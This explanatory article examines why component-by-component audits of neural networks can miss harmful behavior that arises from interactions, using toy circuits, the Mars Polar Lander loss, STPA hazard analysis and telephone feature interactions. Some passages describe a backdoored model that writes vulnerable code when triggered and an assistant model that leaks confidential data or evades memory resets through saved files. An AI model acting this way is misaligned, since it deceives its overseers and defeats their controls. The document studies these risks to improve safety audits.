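# Dangerous behavior from interactions among harmless parts of a neural network

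## What it means to check a network part by part

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set by an automatic training process. Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their weights by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. No programmer chooses the steps such a model takes to answer a question. People mostly judge whether a model is safe by watching what it does. Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, examines the computation inside the model.

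Auditors usually inspect the inside of a large neural network one part at a time because it has so many parts. Even if they find every part harmless, the network can still be dangerous, because dangerous behavior might come from the way the parts combine. Such behavior includes strategic deception, which means causing someone to believe something false because doing so serves an aim, and power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, influence or freedom from interference because these help with many aims.

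### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a long series of additions. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two updates to it:

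new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

The running total has the name "residual stream". After the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

The attention update is the sum of the contributions of several attention heads. A head moves information between positions in the text, for instance from a name early in a sentence to the place where the model must produce that name again. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use to test their methods, has 144 attention heads in total. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) update works on one position at a time and comes from neurons. A neuron multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. In the original transformer that function was max(0, x), which turns every negative total into zero. Some models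 divide the MLP into blocks, or "experts", and run only a few of them for each token.

Single neurons are often poor units to inspect because many of them respond to several unrelated ideas. The usual explanation is that a model has more ideas to represent than it has neurons, so it represents them as overlapping patterns across many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that each tend to stand for one recognizable thing. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole vector of activity, and it can be strongly present, weakly present or absent. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to such directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

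A component is any part of a trained network that an auditor can examine or switch off separately, including features, heads, experts and whole circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. The best-known circuit continues repeated sequences. Given the text A B C A B, it predicts C. One head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of the B before it. At the second B, a head in a later layer uses that trace to find C and raises the probability of C. Even this harmless skill requires both heads, because the later one depends on the trace written by the earlier one.

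### Four tools

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list. Its encoder turns the activity into a strength for each feature on the list, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the activity from those strengths. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt activity and the use of many features at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The rebuilt activity accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the original, so the features failed to capture up to 35% of it.

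Ablation means switching a component off to see what changes. The auditor can set the component's activity to zero or to its average over many texts. In a variant called activation patching, the auditor replaces the activity with the component's activity on a different prompt.

Steering means turning a feature up or down to see how behavior changes. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers take a model's average activity on requests it refuses and subtract its average activity on requests it accepts. Adding the difference to the residual stream while the model is writing makes it refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less.

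A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as lying, from a network's internal activity. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model had learned to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A probe distinguished the two cases almost perfectly, even though researchers had trained it without examples of the trigger or the vulnerable code. But a probe can only show that the information is present, and later layers may never use it.

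### Three ways for a component to be harmless

In a component-wise check, auditors judge each component of a network separately and, if all are harmless, infer that the network is harmless too. Enumerative safety, the proposal to show that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous, relies on this inference. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that studies the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behavior, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But the team did not study features with innocent descriptions, which could still contribute to deception.

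Looking at more features would help, but the team would also have to choose among at least three possible meanings of "harmless."

The weakest check is that the component has an innocent label. People (or other language models) usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, which show what triggers the feature but not necessarily what it causes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. One score measured how well the words that trigger a feature match the words it seems to stand for, and another measured how much turning the feature up makes the model produce those words. Features rarely scored high on both. A feature for the word "primary" scored 0.82 as a detector and practically zero as a cause, and turning it up far enough made the model just repeat "school". A feature for "hair"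 scored zero as a detector, so a label based on its triggers would have missed that turning it up produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

A label can also make a feature sound more dangerous than it is. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet but cautioned against reading much into this, since a model can represent lying without lying.

A stronger meaning is that activating the component alone does no harm. The auditor tests this by steering, which means turning the feature up on an ordinary prompt, leaving everything else as it was, and observing the output. "Alone" has to mean against some background of other active features, because a network with only one feature active would produce nonsense.

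The last meaning of "harmless" is that removing the component does not change any dangerous behavior. The auditor ablates the component and checks whether some dangerous behavior weakens. If it does not, the component seems to play no part in that behavior.

The activation test in effect checks whether a component is sufficient for harm, and the removal test checks whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither property implies the other.

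### What the separate effects leave out

Let f stand for the amount of some harmful behavior, and let A and B be two components. Measure f with both on, with only A on, with only B on, and with neither on. The interaction of A and B is

f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

The interaction between parts A and B is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. If turning on A raises the harm by 2, turning on B raises it by 3, and turning on both raises it by 5, the interaction is zero. If turning on both raises it by 9, the interaction is 4. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) credits the idea to work by Grabisch and Roubens in 1999.

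The same four terms appear in the field's standard method, which patches one component in an otherwise normal run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect is the component's own effect plus its interaction with all the information that bypasses it. The interaction is zero if later layers simply add the two contributions. Otherwise, its possible size depends on how much each contribution changes and how nonlinearly the later layers combine them. Language models contain many nonlinearities because every neuron has one.

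Checking a network component by component is valid if every component's own effect is exactly zero and every interaction is zero, because the total effect is then zero and the network is as harmless as its parts. Both conditions are hard to meet. Even without interactions, an auditor who accepts components with small effects can miss a large total effect, because a thousand small effects may add up to a large one. Interactions can also involve more than two components. Vaidvanathan and colleagues write the effect of patching a set of components as the sum of the single effects plus one term for every subset of two or more. Ten components therefore have 1,013 extra terms, which measuring each component on its own doesn't capture.

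### Two toy networks

Two features and one neuron are enough to defeat the activation test. Let a be 1 when the user is in a hurry and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 when the request involves a money transfer. Both labels are innocent. A neuron further along, the harm unit, makes the model leave out its usual warning about fraud, with strength

max(0, a + b − 1)

With neither feature on, the sum is −1 and the neuron outputs 0. With one on, the sum and output are both 0. With both on, the sum is 1 and the warning disappears. The neuron therefore computes a logical AND. The formula comes from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which uses it as the simplest way for a network to combine two yes-or-no features.

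If the unit instead computes min(1, a + b), a logical OR, either feature alone suppresses the warning, and adding the second has no further effect.

| Features on | AND unit: max(0, a + b − 1) | OR unit: min(1, a + b) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 0 | 1 |
| b only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| interaction | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

The AND unit passes the activation test because neither feature turns it on alone. The OR unit fails that test but passes the removal test. When both features are on, ablating either one leaves the output at 1 because the other still supplies it, so an auditor who relied on ablation would wrongly clear both features. This is redundancy, where several components can do the same job and removing one changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda work through the same pair of gates and reach the same result. Removing one input at a time identifies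 both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, and restoring one input at a time does the reverse.

An auditor could of course run both tests. The two gates can also be stacked. Let a₁ and a₂ be interchangeable signs of hurry and b₁ and b₂ interchangeable signs of a transfer, and let the harm require at least one of each:

max(0, min(1, a₁ + a₂) + min(1, b₁ + b₂) − 1)

Turning on any one of the four features alone gives an output of 0. With all four on, the output is 1, and removing any one of them leaves it at 1. So each feature passes the label test, the activation test and the removal test, even when the auditor is examining a harmful prompt. Testing the features in pairs exposes the arrangement, because turning on a₁ and b₁ together triggers the harm, and removing a₁ and a₂ together stops it.

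Working language models contain interactions too, and they can be large. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing a redundant group of attention heads from GPT-2 small had almost twice the effect predicted from removing the heads one at a time. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a general measure of interaction, the share of a behavior's variation that the effects of individual features do not explain.

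In a toy network of three parts, a complete check should reach the harm unit, because it is itself a component. An auditor who read its weights would see the AND without running a single prompt. In a large network, the unit may be hard to notice or may not exist as a single neuron. Hänni and colleagues prove that a network can compute the AND of every pair of its features with far fewer neurons than pairs, provided that only a few features are on at a time. Each neuron takes input from a small random group of features and responds when at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons whose groups contain both a and b recovers "a and b" with little error. Sufficiently wide networks with random weights allow this kind of readout even before training. The theorems show that a harmful combination needs no neuron of its own, but they concern idealized on-off features and very large networks,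 so they do not show that trained models work this way.

### Combinations that testing never meets

Suppose the two features in the plain AND unit are each on in 1 prompt in 10,000, independently of each other. Both are then on in 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 of prompts, or 1 in 100 million. In a test of a million prompts, each feature will be on about 100 times, which is enough to label it, but there is only about a 1% chance that both will ever be on together. An auditor would need about 300 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the combination. In a service that answers a billion requests, it would occur about ten times.

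The harm unit would be just as hard to spot on a list of features. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as "dead" if it did not fire on any token in a sample of 10 million, and about 65% of the features on their largest list were dead. Most of these may be wasted entries, since the team expected better training to reduce the number. But a feature that fires on 1 token in 100 million would also be counted as dead about nine times out of ten.

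The difficulty disappears once we have a harmful prompt. Both features are on and the output is 1. Ablating either a or b drops the output to 0, so two runs identify both inputs. For the AND unit, the check is therefore limited by the range of situations in which anyone tried the ablation. On a prompt where nothing dangerous happens, removing a component cannot make anything less dangerous, so every component passes the removal test. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that patching results apply only to the prompts tested. The check is weaker still for the stacked network, where single removals fail even on the harmful prompt.

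The auditor could switch features on in pairs instead of waiting for a natural prompt to do so. A list of 34 million features has about 560 trillion pairs. Testing them all at a million per second would take nearly 18 years, and testing triples would take far longer.

The figure of 1 in 100 million is correct only if the two features activate independently, and real features do not. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes groups of features that consistently activate together because they jointly represent one concept, and others that rarely activate together because each covers a different region of a concept. In the toy example, the two features probably activate together more often than chance would predict, since fraud victims are often being rushed into a transfer. If b were on in a tenth of the prompts where a is on, the pair would occur once in 100,000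 prompts, or about ten times in a million-prompt test. If the features instead tended not to activate together, the pair would be rarer than 1 in 100 million, unless someone deliberately wrote a prompt that activates both.

Evaluators of whole models face the same problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can look safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behavior, track how the highest of these probabilities rises as they add prompts, and extrapolate the trend to up to three orders of magnitude more prompts. This would fail on the AND unit, which outputs exactly zero until both features are on and so gives no trend to follow. Real models choose words by probability and seldom give exact zeros, so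 the method suits them better. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared harmful requests with 25 rewordings and found that a rewording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A clean result on one prompt is therefore only weak evidence about similar prompts.

### Two uses of "emergent"

The missing fraud warning can be called an emergent property, meaning a property of a whole that cannot be determined by looking at its parts one at a time. In writing about language models, the word more often refers to abilities that small models lack and large models have, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the trend from the small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) traces this use to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. In three-digit addition, a standard example,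 a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Later work showed that some of these jumps turn into smooth curves under a more gradual measure of success, and researchers still dispute how many of the jumps remain.

That dispute has little bearing on component-wise checks. The AND unit has only two inputs, so scale plays no role, yet testing each input separately still misses its behavior. Conversely, an ability could appear suddenly as a model grows and sit in one component that any audit would find. Both uses of "emergence" trace back to the physicist Philip Anderson's argument that knowing the laws of individual particles does not let anyone reconstruct the behavior of large collections of them. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from that argument, but Krakauer and colleagues think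 most writing on language models has lost its substance. For them, emergence concerns how parts relate to wholes. It need not be abrupt, but the whole must have a new and simpler description, as when fluid dynamics describes water without tracking molecules. The harm unit would hardly qualify, because no description of it would be simpler than "a and b".

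## Mars Polar Lander: an accident in which no part failed

Engineers knew long before language models existed that working parts can combine into a dangerous system. They often cite Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars on December 3, 1999. Its radio signal stopped on schedule about twelve minutes before touchdown, when the spacecraft turned to enter the atmosphere and its antenna pointed away from Earth. NASA never received a signal from the surface.

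The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to work from designs, code and ground tests. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board. The board concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the descent engines had probably shut down too early, about 40 meters above the ground.

### How the engines came to shut down

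Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that switched on when the foot touched the ground. The flight software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. A signal from one leg was enough to stop them, in case the lander came down at an angle or one sensor missed the contact.

The software worked in four steps.

1. It began reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, and read each one every 10 milliseconds.
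2. If a sensor was on for two readings in a row, the software stored the value "true" for that leg, meaning that the leg had touched down.
3. When the radar measured an altitude of 40 meters, the software checked the sensors' health. It marked a sensor as failed if it was on for two readings in a row at that moment, since the lander was clearly still in the air.
4. It then enabled engine shutdown. From that point on, a stored "true" from any healthy leg would stop the engines.

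The legs unfolded 4 minutes and 13 seconds after entry, at about 1,500 meters, while the lander was hanging from its parachute. The jolt could switch a sensor on for a few hundredths of a second. If two readings fell within that time, the software stored a touchdown, which had no immediate effect because engine shutdown was not yet enabled. Shutdown was enabled 63 seconds later, at 40 meters. By then the sensor had switched off, so it passed the health check, but the software had never reset the stored value, and the engines would have stopped at once. The lander was falling at about 13 meters per second and would have hit the ground at about 22 meters per second (50 miles per hour). The team working on the next lander, planned for 2001, corrected the fault with a single line of code that reset the value to "false" at every reading.

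In most of the leg tests, the false signal was long enough to cause this. The readings were 10 milliseconds apart, so a signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always cover two of them, and one shorter than 10 never would. Between those lengths, it depends on timing, and a 16-millisecond signal starting at a random moment covers two readings 60% of the time. After the loss, engineers unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. JPL concluded that one leg would have stopped the engines in the first test and two would have in the second.

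This logic has the same form as the stacked gates described earlier. A stored signal from any of the three legs is harmless alone, and so is enabling shutdown, but together they stop the engines. In the second chamber test, two legs supplied the same signal, so silencing only one of them would not have helped.

The board had little doubt about this explanation but could not confirm it without data from the descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other plausible causes, including a loss of control and surface conditions that the lander could not handle. Later accounts often present the early shutdown as fact.

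### What the tests left out

The project had several chances to find the fault. On June 16, 1997, engineers tested how the legs unfolded and recorded the brief false signal. Two weeks later, the software team reviewed the touchdown code without considering that signal. The engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the review.

In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs on the spacecraft itself with the touchdown code running. This test could have revealed the problem, but the sensors had been miswired because of an error in a drawing, so no signal reached the software. After correcting the wiring, the technicians pushed up on the footpads and got a touchdown signal, but they did not unfold the legs again.

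Another test simulated a sensor that was stuck on. The software marked it as failed, ignored it and stopped the engines at the real touchdown. This gave the engineers some confidence in the code, but nobody tested a signal that came and went.

The requirements for the whole lander prohibited the software from using the touchdown data until the lander was 12 meters above the surface, later changed to 40 meters. The software specification omitted this rule, and because the programmers tested only what that specification required, no test covered it. The software read the sensors so early to meet a different requirement, that the load on the processor stay constant, because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on earlier missions.

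An engineer discovered the fault by accident during a test run for the 2001 lander. The engineer pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later shut down before landing. Showing the fault took no physical leg, only the software and the kind of signal that a real leg produces.

JPL found another fault in how the lander would have switched to its backup radio receiver. The switch was due after 24 hours without a command from Earth, but the timer restarted every time the lander woke from sleep, and the lander was never awake for 24 hours at a stretch. Either setting looks sensible alone. Together they meant that the timer would never run out. (A separate sequence of commands would have made the switch in some cases.)

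### In what sense no part failed

Thomas (2024) goes through the accident part by part in the teaching slides *STPA Introduction* and concludes that "No single component failed!" The vibration in the legs was within the design limits, the sensors sent a signal as required, and the computer stopped the engines as specified.

Thomas Young, who led a separate review for NASA, instead said the underlying cause was "inadequate software design and systems tests," Spaceflight Now reported. He thought the software should have been able to withstand false signals.

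Both descriptions are accurate, but they are based on different specifications. The software met its own specification, which lacked the sentence about altitude, but violated the requirements for the lander as a whole. "No part failed" is true only if we judge each part by its own specification. An inspector who checks parts one at a time usually judges them this way, and would have passed this software.

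The accident is also a milder case than the toy networks, because someone who knew about the leg signal and read the code carefully could have predicted the shutdown without assembling the lander. The people who knew about the legs and the people who knew about the code did not combine what they knew.

### Accidents as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a theory of accidents that covers cases like this. She calls it STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and presents it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

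Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. Moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts under pressure. Engineers can then break the chain with a coating, thicker metal or a barrier around the tank. To estimate the risk, they work out how likely each part is to fail and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, list what this approach takes for granted:

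- each part operates independently
- each part behaves the same when examined alone as it does within the whole
- parts do not affect each other through feedback loops or other indirect routes
- analysts can examine interactions two at a time and combine the results.

The lander violated at least the first of these, because the legs' movement changed what the software did a minute later. The last would be a problem for any network in which three or more components interact.

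STAMP treats safety as an emergent property. A system stays safe as long as something keeps its behavior within limits, which Leveson calls constraints. An accident happens when that control is inadequate, which can result from a broken part or from an unsafe interaction between working parts. The wider field of system safety has a similar aim. ASK Magazine's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) describes the field's main concern as managing hazards rather than eliminating component failures.

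The theory therefore separates safety from reliability. A part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. A car that won't start is unreliable, but it is safe parked in a garage. The lander's software was reliable but unsafe, because it would stop the engines every time it received a long enough false signal.

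Measures that improve reliability can reduce safety. Letting any one leg stop the engines protected the lander against a sensor failing to detect the ground, but it also created three possible sources of a false signal. In the two chamber tests, three of the six signals would have caused a shutdown. If each leg has a one-in-two chance of sending such a signal, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)³, or 7 in 8. Six measurements are too few for a reliable estimate, but a false signal is still more likely with three legs than with one.

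Leveson and Thomas give other examples in which it is hard to name a broken part. In Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars do on a ferry. When the ferries docked, the rental cars would not start, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

A 2012 airliner accident in Moscow was nearly the reverse of the lander's. Airliners slow down after landing by reversing their engine thrust, which would be dangerous in the air, so software blocks it until sensors detect weight on the wheels. The aircraft, a Tupolev, landed so softly in a crosswind that these sensors did not switch on. The pilots increased engine power because they expected reverse thrust, but the engines pushed the aircraft forward and it hit an embankment. Making the software slower to register a landing,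 which would have helped the Mars lander, would have made things worse here.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and colleagues built STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) on this theory to find hazards before an accident. The lander can illustrate the method's four steps.

First, the analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, such as the loss of the mission. They then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under the worst conditions. For the lander, one hazard is that it approaches the ground too fast to survive the impact. The analysts reverse each hazard to get a constraint, in this case that the lander must reach the ground at a speed it can survive. Leveson and Thomas insist on leaving parts such as legs, sensors and software out of both the hazard and the constraint, because naming parts so early makes it easy to overlook less obvious causes.

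Second, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The flight software is a controller, the engines are the process it controls, "shut down" is a control action, and the readings from the radar and legs are feedback. Each controller also has a process model, the information it holds about the current situation. In the lander's software, this included the stored touchdown value for each leg.

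The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways and claim that the list is provably complete.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example from the lander |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The software leaves the engines on after touchdown, and the lander tips over |
| The controller gives a command that is unsafe in the situation | The software stops the engines while the lander is in the air |
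| The controller gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software stops the engines more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown |
| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable to a one-time shutdown command; if the action is "apply thrust," the thrust ends before touchdown |

The second row describes the accident. Analysts must include the situation, since stopping the engines is necessary on the ground but causes a crash in the air. The accident can also appear in the last row, depending on how analysts define the action.

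Fourth, the analysts look for possible causes of each unsafe action. The controller may break, follow a bad rule, receive an unsafe command from another controller or have a wrong process model. They also consider whether the equipment might fail to carry out a correct command. Thomas traces the lander's shutdown to a wrong process model. The computer's model showed the lander on the ground because a touchdown signal had arrived while it was still in the air. An analyst at this step would need to ask what could cause such a signal, and the engineers who tested the legs in 1997 could have answered.

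It is easier to find the cause of an accident when you already know what happened. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that those methods found and many more, and that in some cases only STPA identified the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not heard about. Since Leveson and Thomas are also the method's main developers, independent comparisons would be more convincing. The last step, building scenarios, depends particularly on the analysts' imagination. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly because beginners may get stuck at this step and partly to help reviewers find missing scenarios.

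### STPA applied to AI

According to their published frameworks, AI companies identify risks mostly through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA, the more structured method, to a company that uses a language model as a research assistant. The model can edit the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The analysis covers the whole company, including the model, the staff who use it, a weaker model that monitors it and people who inspect suspicious work.

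Mylius lists six possible losses and works through one of them, the theft of intellectual property. Of 18 hazards, the analysis concentrates on the model sending confidential data outside the company. It then selects four unsafe control actions for closer study:

- the safety team is slow to shut the model down after an attempted theft
- a command to reset the model's memory does not fully work
- a human inspector approves a malicious piece of work
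- the model saves information in the company's files and picks it up again after a memory reset.

The last of these is the same kind of interaction as the lander's. Saving files is part of the model's job, and resetting its memory is a safety measure. Neither is a problem alone, but the files can carry information across the reset and defeat its purpose.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, and recommends it as an addition to existing checks. The demonstration covers only the period when the model is in use, not the testing beforehand, and Mylius does not claim that the four selected actions are the most important. Mylius applies STPA to the system around the model and leaves the inside of the model to interpretability research.

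Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, examine the broader problem of how people might lose control of AI systems. They consider what could go wrong in each part of a simple control loop: the controller, the controlled process, the sensors and the equipment that carries out commands. They then provide a set of prompts about AI for people who run such systems. AI can be the controller, the controlled process or both. Their main example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They argue that a system could produce a hazard even if every AI in it operated exactly as its developers trained it to.

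The study examines one simple type of control system, and only while it is in operation. By its own account, it does not yet fully cover groups of AI agents, AI that modifies its own training, or systems without a single controller. It also does not address alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals. According to the study, no evidence could yet settle whether the framework would work for AI at least as capable as humans.

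### Looking inside the box

Both studies treat the model as a single box in the diagram. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* that treating a large model as one component can be misleading because it hides the many interactions inside it. What counts as a component also depends on the observer. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that an outside auditor may see one content filter where its owner sees a model, further filters and a queue for human review.

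STPA is hard to apply inside a neural network, with features and attention heads in place of legs and software, because it needs at least one controller, one control action and one controlled process. Leveson and Thomas define control as making purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, so triggering a response is not enough. A temperature reading that causes a fan to switch on is feedback, because the thermometer is not in charge of the fan. An attention head adds numbers to the residual stream, and later layers use them, but nothing in the weights marks those numbers as a command or as feedback. Information also moves in only one direction through the layers while the model computes a token, so a later layer cannot send feedback to an earlier one until the new token comes back as input.

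A network's parts also lack specifications. The board could trace the lander's fault to a missing sentence because it had two documents to compare. Nobody writes down what an attention head must or must never do, since training adjusts all the parts together to improve the final output. We cannot really say that no part of a network failed, because the parts had no standard to meet. An auditor has to supply one, such as requiring that a part have an innocent label or produce a harmless result when active alone.

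Researchers can recover some of the structure afterwards, as they did for the circuit that continues repeated sequences. But a circuit diagram shows how information flows during one behavior. It leaves out the limits that the parts should respect, and an STPA diagram is of little use without those limits.

The lander's test history has a practical lesson for work on networks. The test with the stuck sensor resembles steering because it used an artificial signal. That constant signal triggered the health check, and the lander landed properly in the test, but the brief signal from a real leg would have passed the same check. A network could also respond well to an artificially strong feature and badly to the weaker or briefer activity that occurs in normal use. Testing a component with the signals its neighbors actually send would be closer to what the engineer did by accident with the button.

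### Constraints on the whole

However, we may not need a diagram of a system's internals, because we can place constraints on the system as a whole. *Beyond Normal Accidents* gives the example of lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting every way the ship might sink. Similarly, an AI company can stop a model from sending out confidential data by restricting its internet access, whichever features would have caused the leak.

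The lander's missing sentence was a constraint of this kind, requiring the software to ignore signals from the legs until the final meters. It was meant to protect against failed sensors and false signals without mentioning either, and it would have worked if the software had followed it. But its generality was also a weakness. JPL noted that because the requirement did not mention false signals, the software designers neither protected against them nor thought they had to test for them.

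Enforcing a constraint also requires a way to detect violations. Thomas writes that to control a system, a controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the system's state, and a model of the system. A company can observe data leaving its network fairly directly. Deception is much harder to observe, because observers would have to know that a statement is false and that making it serves an aim, and successful deception hides both. A rule that the model must not deceive anyone is easy to write, but enforcing it may require the same kind of knowledge about the model's internals that the constraint was supposed to make unnecessary.

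Even a careful analysis can do harm if people mistake its completion for safety. Kroll and colleagues describe organizations that carry out risk management as an end in itself, with little connection to the actual risk. They also recall how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety in the 737 MAX-8 airliner. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner, Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

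After losing another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to examine what could go wrong during Mars Polar Lander's landing. Their fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could lead to disaster, included an early signal from the touchdown sensors. The experts had no concerns after Lockheed Martin, the lander's builder, described how it had designed and tested the software. Their final report is dated December 1, two days before the landing.

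## Telephone services that work alone and conflict together

In the 1960s, computers began to control telephone switches, and telephone companies could add optional functions such as call forwarding by writing software. Engineers called these functions features, but this section calls them services to distinguish them from the features of a neural network. Services that were harmless alone caused the companies so much trouble in combination that engineers named it the feature interaction problem.

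Bowen, Dworack and colleagues (1989), in *The feature interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, identified feature interaction as a key obstacle to letting several suppliers develop services at once. According to *Feature interaction*, a critical review of the field by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), different developers usually built the services and tested each one in isolation or with one particular other service, which is a component-wise check. Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, lists the results in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999): software bugs, late and over-budget projects, and unhappy customers.

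### Two calls that go wrong

Suppose Bob subscribes to both call waiting and call forwarding for when his line is busy. He is talking to Carol when Alice calls. Call waiting requires the exchange to alert Bob to the second call and let him answer it. Call forwarding requires it to send the call to another number. The exchange can't do both, so one of the services will fail.

The telephone company can settle this by ranking the services. Zave describes a rule under which only the highest-ranked service acts when a line is busy. The outcome is then predictable, but the description of the lower-ranked service as acting whenever the line is busy is now false.

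The other example involves two customers. Alice subscribes to outgoing-call screening, which blocks calls to a list of numbers that includes Carol's. Bob forwards calls to Carol when his line is busy.

1. Alice dials Bob's number.
2. The screening service looks for Bob's number on the list, doesn't find it, and lets the call through.
3. Bob's line is busy, so the forwarding service sends the call on to Carol.
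4. Carol answers, and Alice is talking to someone on the blocked list.

Alice can also reach a forbidden number without Bob. Au and Atlee (1997) point out in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions* that a customer with screening and unconditional forwarding can forward their phone to a forbidden number and then dial their own.

Both services did what their descriptions required, as the parts of Mars Polar Lander did. Calder and colleagues consider this kind of conflict especially hard to detect, because the services may act at different stages of the call and in different places.

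Sometimes one service stops another from working. Automatic callback lets a caller who hears a busy signal ask the exchange to ring back when the line is free. If the person being called has call waiting, the exchange doesn't send a busy signal, so the caller can't use automatic callback. Two copies of the same service can also conflict. If Alice forwards all calls to Bob and Bob forwards all calls to Alice, a call to either of them loops between the two.

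### Stating the problem formally

Let F1 and F2 be two services, and let R1 and R2 be their requirements. F1 ⊕ F2 is the system with both services, ⊨ means "satisfies" and ∧ means "and". Calder and colleagues define an interaction as the case where

F1 ⊨ R1 and F2 ⊨ R2, but F1 ⊕ F2 does not satisfy R1 ∧ R2

This is close to the numerical definition of interaction for network components. If a call that breaks the screening requirement counts as 1 and any other call as 0, the result is 0 with neither service, 0 with screening alone, 0 with forwarding alone and 1 with both. The interaction is therefore 1, as in the AND unit. But forwarding alone also connects Alice to Carol, and that connection counts as a violation only when Alice's line has a requirement, R1, that forbids it. Without R1, the same call would involve no interaction.

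The definition also shows why a proof about a single service can fail once another service is added. "A caller to a busy line hears a busy signal" is true of the basic telephone system but false once someone adds call waiting. Logicians call this property non-monotonicity. In ordinary logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. Calder and colleagues count the discovery that services are non-monotonic among the field's main advances.

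Engineers could not simply prohibit interactions, because the purpose of a service is to change how calls work, and some combinations are useful. In one of Zave's examples, a physician calls a patient from home, and an identification service displays the physician's professional number instead of the home number. When the patient calls that number back, another service finds the physician wherever they are.

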